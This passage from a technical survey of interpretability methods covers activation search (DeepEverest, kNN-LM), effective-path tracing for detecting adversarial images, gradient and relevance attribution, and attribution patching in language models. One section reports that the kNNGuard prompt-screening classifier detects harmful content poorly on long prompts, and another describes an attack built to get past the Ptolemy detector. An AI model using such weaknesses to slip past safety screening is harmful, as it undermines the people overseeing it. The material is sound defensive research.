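Storing every activation of ResNet50 for 10,000 images takes 1.35 TB. For VGG16 on 32 by 32 pixel images it takes 37.8 GB, partly because He and colleagues count convolution, normalisation and ReLU steps as separate layers. Without storage, each query requires running the network on all 10,000 images. A query on ResNet50 took 121.6 seconds on a GPU that was already old in 2021, and running the network accounted for all but 0.2 seconds. Standard search trees took just as long. Search trees and hash tables have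 to be built for a group of neurons chosen in advance, and a layer with thousands of neurons has too many possible groups to index each one.

DeepEverest indexes each neuron separately. It sorts the images by their activation on that neuron, splits them into equal partitions, and stores only each image's partition number and each partition's highest and lowest activations. With 64 partitions, a partition number takes 6 bits, compared with 32 for an activation. To answer a query, the system runs the network on the images that share a partition with the target image, then moves on to neighbouring partitions and stops once no remaining image could be closer than those it has found.

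Suppose the target image has activations of 5 and 2 on two neurons, and its partitions cover 4 to 5.5 on the first neuron and 1.5 to 3 on the second. Both partitions contain the same two other images, with activations of (5.5, 1.5) and (4, 3). Their distances from the target, measured as the sum of absolute differences, are 1 and 2. Every other image lies outside both ranges, so it differs from the target by at least 0.5 on each neuron and at least 1 in total. The system can therefore return (5.5, 1.5) as a nearest neighbour without running the network on images outside these partitions.

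With storage limited to 20% of the size of the full activations, He and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 63.5 times on ResNet50, which would cut a two-minute query to about two seconds. The speed-up shrinks sharply as the query covers more neurons. In a late layer of VGG16, finding the 20 most similar images required running the network on 159 of the 10,000 images for one neuron, 618 for three and 2,227 for ten. With more neurons, the distances between pairs of images become more alike, so the system can rule out fewer images. DkNN compares thousands of neurons at once, so this index would probably speed it up very little.

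DeepEverest takes the group of neurons as an input, so the researcher needs another selector to choose them. One of the standard queries in the DeepEverest paper uses top-k selection.

### Searching the activations of language models

Language models make the storage problem worse because every token produces its own activations. The best-known example is kNN-LM, a method from 2020 that *MLP Memory* (2025) describes. It stores the model's internal representation of each context in a text collection, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the nearest stored contexts and blends the tokens that followed them with the model's own prediction:

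$$p(w \mid c) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(w \mid c) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid c),$$

where $c$ is the context, $w$ the next token and $\lambda$ the weight given to the neighbours. For GPT-2 Small, one of the smallest language models in common use, the store for the Wikipedia collection Wikitext-103 takes nearly 500 GB. *MLP Memory* replaces the store with a network trained to imitate the lookup.

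Another option is to compress the stored activations. *A White-Box Approach to Scalable AI-Explainability* (Geiger, 2025) compares two ways of doing this on MNIST, a custom GPT-2 and an open language model. The first drops zeros and rounds the remaining values, which saves a moderate amount of space and finds nearly the same neighbours as the full data. The second reduces each vector to a short fingerprint, which saves far more space but loses some of the true neighbours. A related thesis, *A Whitebox Approach* (Schmalzer), uses comparisons between activations to trace a model's predictions back to particular training samples.

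A store can also be very small. kNNGuard, a 2026 method for screening prompts, keeps only 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. For each new prompt, it takes the hidden state (the running total that a layer passes on) at the last token in nine layers. It finds the 13 nearest examples in each layer and takes a vote, giving closer examples more weight. If the hidden state has 2,560 numbers, the store holds 2.3 million numbers, about 9 MB, and a search takes 2.3 million multiply-adds, compared with billions for the forward pass.

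Such a small store has to resemble the inputs it is used on. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard on two models with about four billion parameters each. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. With a store of short examples, the hidden-state search detected harmful content with an average AUROC of 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 on those above 1,000. For detecting answers that a source document doesn't support, the average fell from 0.994 to 0.556.

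This happens partly because hidden states shift as prompts get longer, so a long harmless prompt no longer lies near the short harmless ones. Using a separate store of longer examples for long prompts raised the average for harmful content to 0.722. Comparing the hidden state at every 256th token as well, and averaging the two highest risk scores, raised it to 0.828. Detecting unsupported answers in long documents remained difficult, at 0.607 with a store of longer examples. Ronchetti attributes this to the last token's hidden state, which one false sentence among thousands of tokens barely affects.

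## Tracing back from the prediction: the effective path

Tracing back from the prediction returns neurons directly, unlike a nearest-neighbour search. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) start at the output neuron for the predicted class and find the few neurons in the layer below that account for most of its value. They repeat the search for each of those neurons until they reach the first layer. They call the result the image's effective path, by analogy with tools that record which parts of a program run on a given input.

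A path consists of neurons and the connections between them. In a convolutional layer, a neuron here means one channel at one position. Many connections share the same weight because the filter slides across the image.

### One step of the trace

Take a neuron whose value before ReLU is $n$. Let $a_k$ be the activations in the layer below and $w_k$ the weights that connect them to this neuron. The trace keeps the smallest set $K$ of inputs that supplies at least a share $\theta$ of the value:

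$$\min_{K} |K| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k \in K} a_k w_k \ge \theta\, n.$$

To find the set, the algorithm multiplies each activation by its weight, sorts the products from largest to smallest, and adds them up until the total reaches $\theta n$. Qiu and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.5.

In the toy layer the products are 1, −6, 6 and 0, which sum to a score of 1, so the products of the kept neurons must sum to at least 0.5. Neuron 3 is enough by itself at this or any threshold up to 100%, because its product is six times the whole score.

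The trace then moves down to the inputs of neuron 3, which has a value of 3. Suppose it has three of them.

| Input | Activation | Weight into neuron 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Half of 3 is 1.5, so the trace keeps only A. A threshold of 90% would require 2.7, so the trace would keep both A and B. If the trace had kept several neurons in the toy layer, it would repeat this step for each one and combine the results.

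In a convolutional layer, the trace considers only the inputs under the filter. In a max-pooling layer, which passes on the largest value in each small patch of the grid, the trace follows the neuron with that value. Some networks, such as ResNet, have skip connections that carry a layer's output past the next few layers. In these networks, the trace keeps a neuron if either route selects it.

Qiu and colleagues describe the algorithm as a form of back-propagation, but it uses only activations and weights and computes no gradient. A gradient carries the effect on the class score down through every layer, whereas the trace starts afresh at each kept neuron. The algorithm therefore traces back from a neuron that supplied 1% of the class score in the same way as from one that supplied 50%. It marks each neuron as kept or not, and does not rank the ones it keeps.

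### What happens to negative contributions

A negative product can only lower the running total, so the smallest set never contains one. In the toy layer, the trace drops neuron 2 at every threshold, although it is as influential as neuron 3. Dropping it is reasonable if the question is what raised the score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, object that leaving out negative contributions makes the account of the decision incomplete. They also point out that a path can include neurons that have a large value for any input, as with Summit's always-active channels.

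Ignoring negative contributions can also make the trace keep neurons that don't matter. Suppose input A also feeds neuron 2 with a weight of 1. Removing A lowers neuron 3 from 3 to 1 and neuron 2 from 6 to 2, so the score becomes 1 − 2 + 2 + 0 = 1, the same as before. A has no net effect on the score, but it is on the path because the trace followed only the route through neuron 3.

Trained networks contain such cancellations. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), Liu, Ganguli and colleagues studied a neuron in a small digit classifier that was active on images of 3s but added almost nothing to the score for "3". They split its effect over the 16,384 routes through the next two layers and found strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Their measure requires gradients, which they computed at 64 points between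 a black image and the real one.

The trace does avoid one error of some rival methods, which look for a small set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when all the others are switched off. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) reports that such sets contain neurons that were inactive on the original input and became active only after the pruning. An inactive ReLU neuron has an activation of zero, so its product is zero and the trace does not select it.

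### From one image to a class

An image's path is a list of yes-or-no marks, one for each neuron and connection. The class path is the union of the paths of all correctly classified training images of the class, so it can be built one image at a time.

Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) found in *Ptolemy* that class paths start to saturate at around 100 images. A class path is a union of image paths, so it never shrinks, and any activations added by one unusual training image stay in it. Storage doesn't grow with the number of images, so they can be processed as a stream. Storing one bit for each of VGG16's 13.5 million convolutional activations takes about 1.7 megabytes per class, or 1.7 gigabytes for 1,000 classes.

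Different classes have noticeably different paths. In LeNet, a small digit classifier, the paths of two digits share on average about half of their combined connections. The digit 1 overlaps least with the others, at about 35%, while 5 and 8 overlap most, at 60%. Gan and colleagues measured an average overlap of 36.2% between ten ImageNet classes in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 61.2% between the ten CIFAR-10 classes in ResNet18.

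The paths are sparse. Gan and colleagues report that generally fewer than 5% of a network's neurons are on an image's path, even with $\theta$ at 0.9, though for VGG16 that would still allow up to about 680,000 activations. Qiu and colleagues merged the paths of all training images, with $\theta$ at 0.5, and found that the merged path covered less than half of the connections in each network: 13.8% in LeNet, 17.2% in VGG16, 20.5% in AlexNet, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4.

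Qiu and colleagues also report that accuracy drops as soon as they deactivate parts of the merged path, and conclude that the path represents what the network relies on. Removing random connections would have been a useful comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test on ResNet10, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They removed the connections that each method rated least important for a chosen subset of classes. Accuracy was low when they used effective paths to choose the connections, but when they deleted the smallest weights it stayed high until about 45% of the connections were gone. With their own tool, NNSlicer, accuracy was still around 80% after they removed 55%. NNSlicer subtracts each neuron's average activation before tracing back, and it follows both positive and negative contributions. Although Zhang and colleagues were evaluating a competing method, their result is a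 reason to doubt that the effective path picks out the most influential parts of a network.

### Detecting manipulated images

If an attacker changes a photograph of a dog so that the network answers "cat", the image's path may not look like the path of an ordinary cat. Qiu and colleagues measure this as the share of the image's connections that also belong to the path of the predicted class:

$$J = \frac{|S \cap S_p|}{|S|},$$

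where $S$ is the set of connections on the image's path and $S_p$ the set on the class path. They divide by the size of the image's path because the class path is much larger. If an image has 1,000 connections and all of them are among the class's 20,000, $J$ is 1, whereas dividing by the combined set would give 0.05.

They calculate $J$ separately for each layer, and again for a path traced from the network's second choice. For a manipulated image, the second choice is often the true class, so this path fits its class unusually well. The detector subtracts a weighted sum of the second set of similarities from a weighted sum of the first, and flags images that score below a threshold.

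The table gives the detection scores as AUROC. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted one aims for a particular class.

| Network and data | Manipulated images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Untargeted attacks | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Most untargeted attacks | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Targeted CW attack | 0.94 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Large printed-style patch | 0.90 |
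| AlexNet, ImageNet | Unrecognisable images | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Most untargeted attacks | 0.88 to 0.89 |

The untargeted attacks were FGSM, BIM, CW, DeepFool and JSMA, which alters only some of the pixels. BIM was the hardest to detect on ImageNet, at 0.82. The detector mostly beat an earlier one that learns a gate for every channel by retraining on each image, but did slightly worse on patches and random images.

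Qiu and colleagues say that their defence needs no knowledge of a specific attack, but they fitted the detector's weights on a tenth of the manipulated images, drawn from all the attacks. In a separate experiment, they added attack types to the training data one at a time, and the detector also worked on types not yet added, which supports a weaker version of the claim.

Zhang and colleagues tested effective paths against 17 attacks on ResNet10, with a different detector. They trained a decision tree on 10,000 normal images to predict the label from the path, and flagged an image when the tree and the network disagreed. This caught every manipulated image, but on average only 67% of the flagged images were manipulated. The test paired each manipulated image with its original, so the detector must have flagged about half of the normal images too. For an attack that alters a single pixel, only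 50% of the flagged images were manipulated, which means the detector flagged every image. NNSlicer reached 83%, or about one false alarm for every five normal images.

### Why the walk back is slow

The trace needs a forward pass and the individual products that the forward pass summed. VGG16 computes about 15.3 billion of these products in its convolutional layers for one image. Storing them all at four bytes each would take 61 gigabytes, compared with 54 megabytes for the activations.

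Sorting adds more work. A kept neuron in one of VGG16's last convolutional layers has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 inputs. Multiplying each input by its weight takes 4,608 multiplications, and sorting the products takes roughly 56,000 comparisons. An ordinary backward pass needs the multiplications but not the sorting, and it processes a whole layer with a few large matrix operations that run in parallel.

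The trace still adds only a modest amount of arithmetic because it sorts only for the few neurons it keeps. Gan and colleagues put the extra computation at up to 30% of a forward pass for AlexNet with $\theta$ at 0.9. The trace adds much more running time, because sorting and accumulating parallelise poorly. In software, it added 15.4 times the duration of a forward pass on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet50. If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, the trace on ResNet50 adds about half a second, which is too slow for a stream of ten images a second.

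Qiu and colleagues measured tracing times of 1.43 seconds per image for AlexNet and 68.32 seconds for ResNet-50. Detection on AlexNet stopped improving for nearly all attacks once the trace covered the last three layers, and on ResNet-50 it stopped improving within the last ten. Tracing only the layers detection needed cut the times to 0.43 and 0.83 seconds. NNSlicer's trace is also slow, taking about 39 seconds for a single image on ResNet10 and 553 on ResNet18, or 3.4 and 45.2 seconds per image in batches.

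### Ptolemy: faster paths with special hardware

Ptolemy is a neural network chip design with added circuits for sorting products and building paths. These circuits increase the chip's area by 5.2%. Gan and colleagues estimated its speed and energy use with a simulator driven by a detailed circuit design.

The trace uses fewer than 5% of the stored products, so Ptolemy discards them all during the forward pass and recomputes those it needs, which leaves the result unchanged. This reduces the extra memory to 148 megabytes for VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16.

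The larger reductions in time and energy come from approximations. One replaces the share $\theta$ with a fixed threshold, so Ptolemy keeps every product above it and doesn't need to sort. In the toy layer, a threshold of 0.5 would keep neurons 1 and 3. Another selects neurons during the forward pass, taking the most active ones in each layer as soon as the layer finishes. The chip can then select neurons in one layer while computing the next. The table gives time and energy as multiples of a plain forward pass, for AlexNet on ImageNet and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

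| Version | AlexNet time | AlexNet energy | ResNet18 time | ResNet18 energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, share of the value | 12.3 | 7.7 | 195.4 | 105.9 |
| Backward, fixed threshold in the first half of the network | 1.7 | 1.4 | 47.3 | 36.1 |
| Backward, fixed threshold throughout | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 1.16 | 2.1 | about 2 |

Even with special hardware, the original rule is very slow on ResNet18. The forward version adds only 2% to AlexNet's running time, but it selects neurons by activation instead of tracing back from the prediction, so like top-k selection it can miss neuron 3 in the toy layer. Its detection score on AlexNet was only 0.03 below that of Qiu and colleagues' method. This suggests that detecting manipulated images depends little on finding the influential neurons, so a good detection score is weak evidence that a path contains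 them.

Another option is to keep the original rule but stop tracing early. Tracing only AlexNet's last three layers took 1.1 times the time and energy of a forward pass and was virtually as accurate as tracing all eight.

Gan and colleagues also attacked their own detector by altering an image until its activations matched those of a normal image from another class. The attack used activations as a smooth substitute for the path, because a neuron is either on a path or not. Detection got worse as the attack matched more layers, though the detector still caught many altered images. A stronger attack may get past it, since Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also withstood its designers' attack before Sitawarin and Wagner found a stronger one.

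### Other ways to avoid the cost

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, criticise path methods for the time they spend profiling every training image. Their paths have one neuron per layer, where a neuron is a channel's average. They start with a random path and swap one neuron at a time, keeping the swap if the path gets better at separating normal images from anomalous ones. Testing a new image then takes a forward pass and a check of a few numbers. However, the search requires examples of anomalies, and it favours neurons that help to spot them without measuring what produced the prediction.

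For language models, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace back from the prediction with one forward pass and no gradient. Each step starts from a vector $y$ that is the sum of several contributions $z_j$, and scores each by how close it lies to the sum:

$$\text{importance}(z_j) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\, 0\big),$$

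where the double bars add up absolute values. The trace follows every contribution above a set threshold. On 50 examples of a standard task, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for a method that changes parts of the model one by one and reruns it.

Scoring contributions by their closeness to the sum can give very different results from the effective path. In the toy layer, where each contribution is a single number, this rule gives neuron 1 all the importance because its contribution of 1 equals the score. Neuron 3 gets zero because its contribution of 6 is so far above the score. Ferrando and Voita apply the rule to whole vectors and treat each MLP block as one contribution, so their routes don't identify individual neurons.

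## Gradient and relevance scores: from conductance to language-model circuits

The effective path follows contributions back through the network, but it doesn't measure what the output would be without a given neuron. Ablation does, but for each input it needs one forward pass per neuron, plus one for the intact network. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) count 1,376,256 removable rows in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. A row is the set of weights that produces one output number of a layer, so it serves as a neuron here. The count includes rows in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds, ablating every row would take almost four hours for one text and about 20 days for the 128 texts on which they calculate their scores.

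Counting each neuron separately at each token increases the number further. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the total at 2.7 billion for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Researchers therefore estimate the effects of ablation, usually with gradients, instead of measuring them.

### Activation times gradient

Let $F(a)$ be the output score as a function of one neuron's activation $a$. If $F$ were a straight line whose slope is the gradient at the current activation, setting the activation to zero would change the score by

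$$F(a) - F(0) \approx a \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

The right-hand side is activation times gradient. One backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons, so one forward and one backward pass replace the 1.4 million runs.

The estimate is exact in the toy layer because the score is a weighted sum. It can be badly wrong when the function is nonlinear between the current activation and zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) discusses two such cases, which the table shows alongside neuron 3 of the toy layer.

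| Output as a function of the activation | Activation | Slope | Estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy layer, neuron 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| min(a, 1), which stops rising at 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| max(a − 1, 0), which starts rising at 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In the second row the output is saturated, so a small change to the activation doesn't change the output. The neuron therefore scores zero, even though removing the neuron would lower the output from 1 to 0.

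### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, deals with saturation by taking gradients at many points. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. The score of input number $i$, such as one pixel, is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

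$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

Conductance applies the idea to hidden neurons. It splits each input's score according to the neurons through which its effect flows, and the total for neuron $y$ is

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

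The conductances of all the neurons in a layer also add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. But the formula as written requires the slope of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly, and they limited one experiment to 100 images.

The fix came the same year from Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, input $i$ moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$. Multiplying that rate by $\partial y / \partial x_i$ and summing over all inputs gives, by the chain rule, the rate at which the neuron's own activation moves. The sum over inputs therefore disappears:

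$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(s)})}{\partial y}\,\big(y^{(s)} - y^{(s-1)}\big),$$

where $x^{(s)}$ is the $s$-th of $n$ equally spaced points between the baseline and the input, and $y^{(s)}$ is the neuron's activation there. This is integrated gradients taken at the hidden layer, along whatever path the activations follow as the input changes. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, which serve every neuron in the network.

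For the saturated neuron, five steps take the activation through 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. With 25 steps the sum is 0.96, and the exact value is 1.

Conductance can differ from ablation even when its scores sum exactly to the change in the output. Suppose the output is min(y₁ + y₂, 1) and both neurons have an activation of 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both get an ablation score of zero. Removing both brings the output to 0. Conductance gives each neuron 0.5, which divides the whole change between them. This seems more useful when neurons are redundant.

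Later researchers often used simpler versions of conductance. One of them, which Arora and colleagues describe in their comparison of the variants, averages the gradient over the path and then multiplies by the neuron's total change. This goes wrong if the neuron changes only while its gradient is small. Suppose the output is min(w + y, 1), where w rises steadily from 0 to 2, and y stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises to 1. By the time y starts to rise, the output is already saturated, so y's conductance is 0. The simpler version gives y a score of 0.5 and w a score of 1, which sum to 1.5, although the output changes by only 1.

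### How many steps, and whether they help

Shrikumar and colleagues tested how the number of steps affects the scores' accuracy on a small digit classifier. They took the tenth of a layer's neurons whose activations had moved furthest from baseline, reset them to baseline, and compared the actual change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 with 10 steps and 458.5 with 100, so the extra steps did not help. Multiplying a single gradient by the neuron's difference from baseline did equally well, with an error of 457.3, and took 14 seconds instead of 564. They warn against generalising from this result, because other networks may saturate more.

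Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scoring methods on InceptionV1, treating each channel as a neuron. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten highest-scoring channels under each method and correlated the scores with the effect of ablating each channel separately. The correlation was 0.07 for raw activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They expected the last result, since ablating one channel at a time is close to measuring the gradient.

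Conductance did better in their second test. They used each method to choose a few channels for telling apart five classes, such as five kinds of boat, and trained a classifier on only those channels. The table gives the accuracy over four such sets of classes.

| Method | 5 channels | 10 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Activation times gradient | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
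| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Conductance is clearly better with five channels, but most of its advantage is gone with twenty. This test measures whether the channels carry information about a class, which is weaker evidence of influence than ablation. On the photographs, ablating an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels, out of 5,484, was enough to change the network's prediction.

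### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn, from last to first. Under the basic rule, every neuron passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k,$$

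where $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, $a_j$ the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer below, and $w_{jk}$ the weight between them. Nothing is lost on the way, so each layer's relevances add up to the output score.

In the toy layer, the score is 1 and the neurons' relevances are their contributions, 1, −6, 6 and 0. Neuron 3 then divides its relevance of 6 among its inputs A, B and C. Multiplied by their weights, these inputs were 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 3.

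| Input | Product | Share of neuron 3's value | Relevance from neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2/3 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 1/2 | 3 |
| C | −0.5 | −1/6 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 6 |

If A also feeds neuron 2 with a weight of 1, it supplies 4 of that neuron's value of 6. It therefore receives two thirds of the neuron's relevance of −6, or −4, which brings its total to 4 − 4 = 0. This is correct because removing A leaves the score unchanged, but the effective path kept A.

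Activation times gradient also gives A zero because, in a ReLU network, it produces the same scores as the basic rule. Dividing a neuron's relevance by its value leaves only the slope. The basic rule therefore has the same problem with saturation. It can also produce huge scores. For example, a neuron whose value of 0.01 is the sum of 5 and −4.99 gives its two inputs 500 and −499 times its own relevance. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to prevent this.

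LRP differs more from a plain gradient in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They contain several operations that are not weighted sums. Arora and colleagues use a version called RelP, short for relevance patching, which treats each of these operations as a multiplication by a fixed number:

- Attention adds up information from other tokens using weights that the model calculates for each text. RelP holds the weights at the values they had in the forward pass.
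- Normalisation divides a layer's input by its overall size, and RelP holds the size constant.
- The smooth function in the MLP's gate multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. RelP holds the factor constant.

One product remains, because an MLP neuron multiplies its gate by its up-projection and both depend on the input. Suppose they are 3 and 2, so the activation is 6. The slope is 2 with respect to the gate and 3 with respect to the up-projection, so value times slope gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves both scores so that they sum to the activation. With this half rule, the scores add up as they do in integrated gradients, but RelP needs only one backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

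Holding the attention weights fixed has a drawback. A neuron gets no credit for changing which tokens the model attends to.

### Attribution patching: comparing two inputs

Zero is often an odd replacement value, since a neuron may never be near zero in normal use. Activation patching instead uses the neuron's activation on a second, slightly different input. To study grammar, for example, a researcher might pair "The parents", which should continue with "are", with "The parent", which should continue with "is". Patching still requires a separate forward pass for each neuron.

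Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. With $x$ as the original input, $\tilde{x}$ as the second one and $\mathcal{L}$ as the measure of behaviour, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is", the estimate for neuron $n$ is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(\tilde{x}) - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}.$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Suppose the toy layer's activations on the second input are 10, 5, 3 and 1. Only neuron 2 has changed, so its score is (5 − 6) × (−1) = 1 and the others score zero. A neuron that is equally active on both inputs always scores zero, which removes the always-active channels that were a problem for Summit.

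Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which attribution patching misses influential parts of a model. The first occurs when attention is saturated, meaning that almost all of it already goes to one token. The gradient is then near zero, even if the second input would move the attention elsewhere. Their fix recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after. This adds less compute than two forward passes.

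The second problem affects neurons as well. A neuron can act on the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. An estimate that makes the indirect effect 10% too large gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. The fix is to run the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. In at least some of these runs, the two effects no longer cancel.

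The table gives the number of passes needed to score all 32 layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B for one input and one output score.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating every row | 1,376,257 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 | 1 |
| Conductance with 10 steps | 11 | 10 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution patching with the fix for cancellation | 2 | 33 |

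Kramár and colleagues suggest ranking all components by their attribution patching estimates, then patching the top-ranked ones exactly. The second step removes false positives and takes one forward pass per component patched.

The remaining error can be large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most influential attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer), the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the rest of the network responding nonlinearly to the change. Nonlinearity in the patched component's own function hardly predicted the error, with a correlation of 0.04.

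Their correction adds the next term of the approximation, which measures the bend:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $M$ is the output score, $\delta$ the change in the activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. On a task in which Llama-3.1-8B has to name the right person at the end of a sentence, this cut the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the change into five steps cut it to 3.5%. On a factual recall task the error only fell from 53.2% to 48.7%. In one small model the single-step correction more than doubled the error, because the change in activation was too large for the approximation.

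The correction matters less for selecting neurons. It reduced the error by only 2% to 7% for neurons measured after their activation function, compared with 72% to 90% for attention heads. Zhang and Wang explain that the output responds almost linearly to those neuron activations. Correcting one component also takes more computation than patching it exactly. By their count, the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while exact patching takes a single forward pass.

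*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), a later paper from the same group, is based on the observation that a few components cause most of the error, and that a component's error is similar across prompts within a task. The method patches those few components exactly and uses the measured errors to correct the estimates for the others.

### Comparing the scores with measured effects

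In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested gradient scores on the links between layers of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. They described each channel by the 50 image patches that activate it most, then removed channels from the layer before and counted how many of those patches remained in its top 50. They scored the channels in the earlier layer using integrated gradients with 50 steps.

For single channels, the correlation between score and measured effect was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks, and close to 1 in some layers of ResNet-50. It fell as the number of channels removed together increased, up to 50. Averaged over group sizes, integrated gradients did better than LRP, a plain gradient and several other methods, and about as well as Gradient SHAP, a related method that took longer to run. The speed comparison used 50 images on a CPU, so it is weak evidence about running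 times on a GPU.

NeurFlow also tests its explanation by removing channels, which Summit did not do for the tench. ResNet-50 labels some photographs without bees as "bee", and Cao and colleagues found channel groups for pink petals and green backgrounds that were strongly active on many of these photographs. Removing either group changed the prediction, while removing random channels had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the network relies on flowers and leaves to recognise bees.

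In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) measured how the probability a language model gives the right answer changes as they move one neuron's activation up or down by as much as 10, in steps of 0.2. This takes 100 runs of the model for each combination of neuron, prompt and answer. They sampled neurons at random because covering all 458,752 MLP neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B would take about 46 million runs per prompt.

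For activation shifts of up to 2, the response was close to a straight line for 92% to 97% of neurons in six of the seven models, and for 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. This helps explain why a single gradient can estimate a neuron's effect well. Several quick estimates were then compared with the slopes measured in Llama2-7B. One of them, the paper's own method, NeurGrad, multiplies the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation.

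| Method | Correlation with measured slope | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.30 | 0.149 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 19.349 s |
| Log-probability increase | 0.65 | 6.086 s |
| NeurGrad | 0.81 | 0.161 s |

For small shifts, a gradient and a measured slope should agree in both sign and size, so the low figure for the plain gradient is surprising. The sizes did agree, with an average correlation of 0.96 over the seven models, so only the signs were wrong. This would happen if the shifts made activations larger in absolute value, so that a positive shift pushed a negative activation further below zero. In that case, the sign factor would correct for how the experiment defines a shift, and the plain gradient would be a better estimate than the table suggests.

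NeurGrad's predictions also held up fairly well for groups of neurons. When Zhao and colleagues moved 4,096 random neurons together by up to 0.5, the summed estimates had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual change.

### A grammar circuit of about a hundred neurons

If the scores are good, a small set of top-ranked neurons should be enough to reproduce a behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a standard benchmark for subject-verb agreement. Each item is a pair of unfinished sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. Some have another noun between the subject and the missing verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They measured the behaviour as the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

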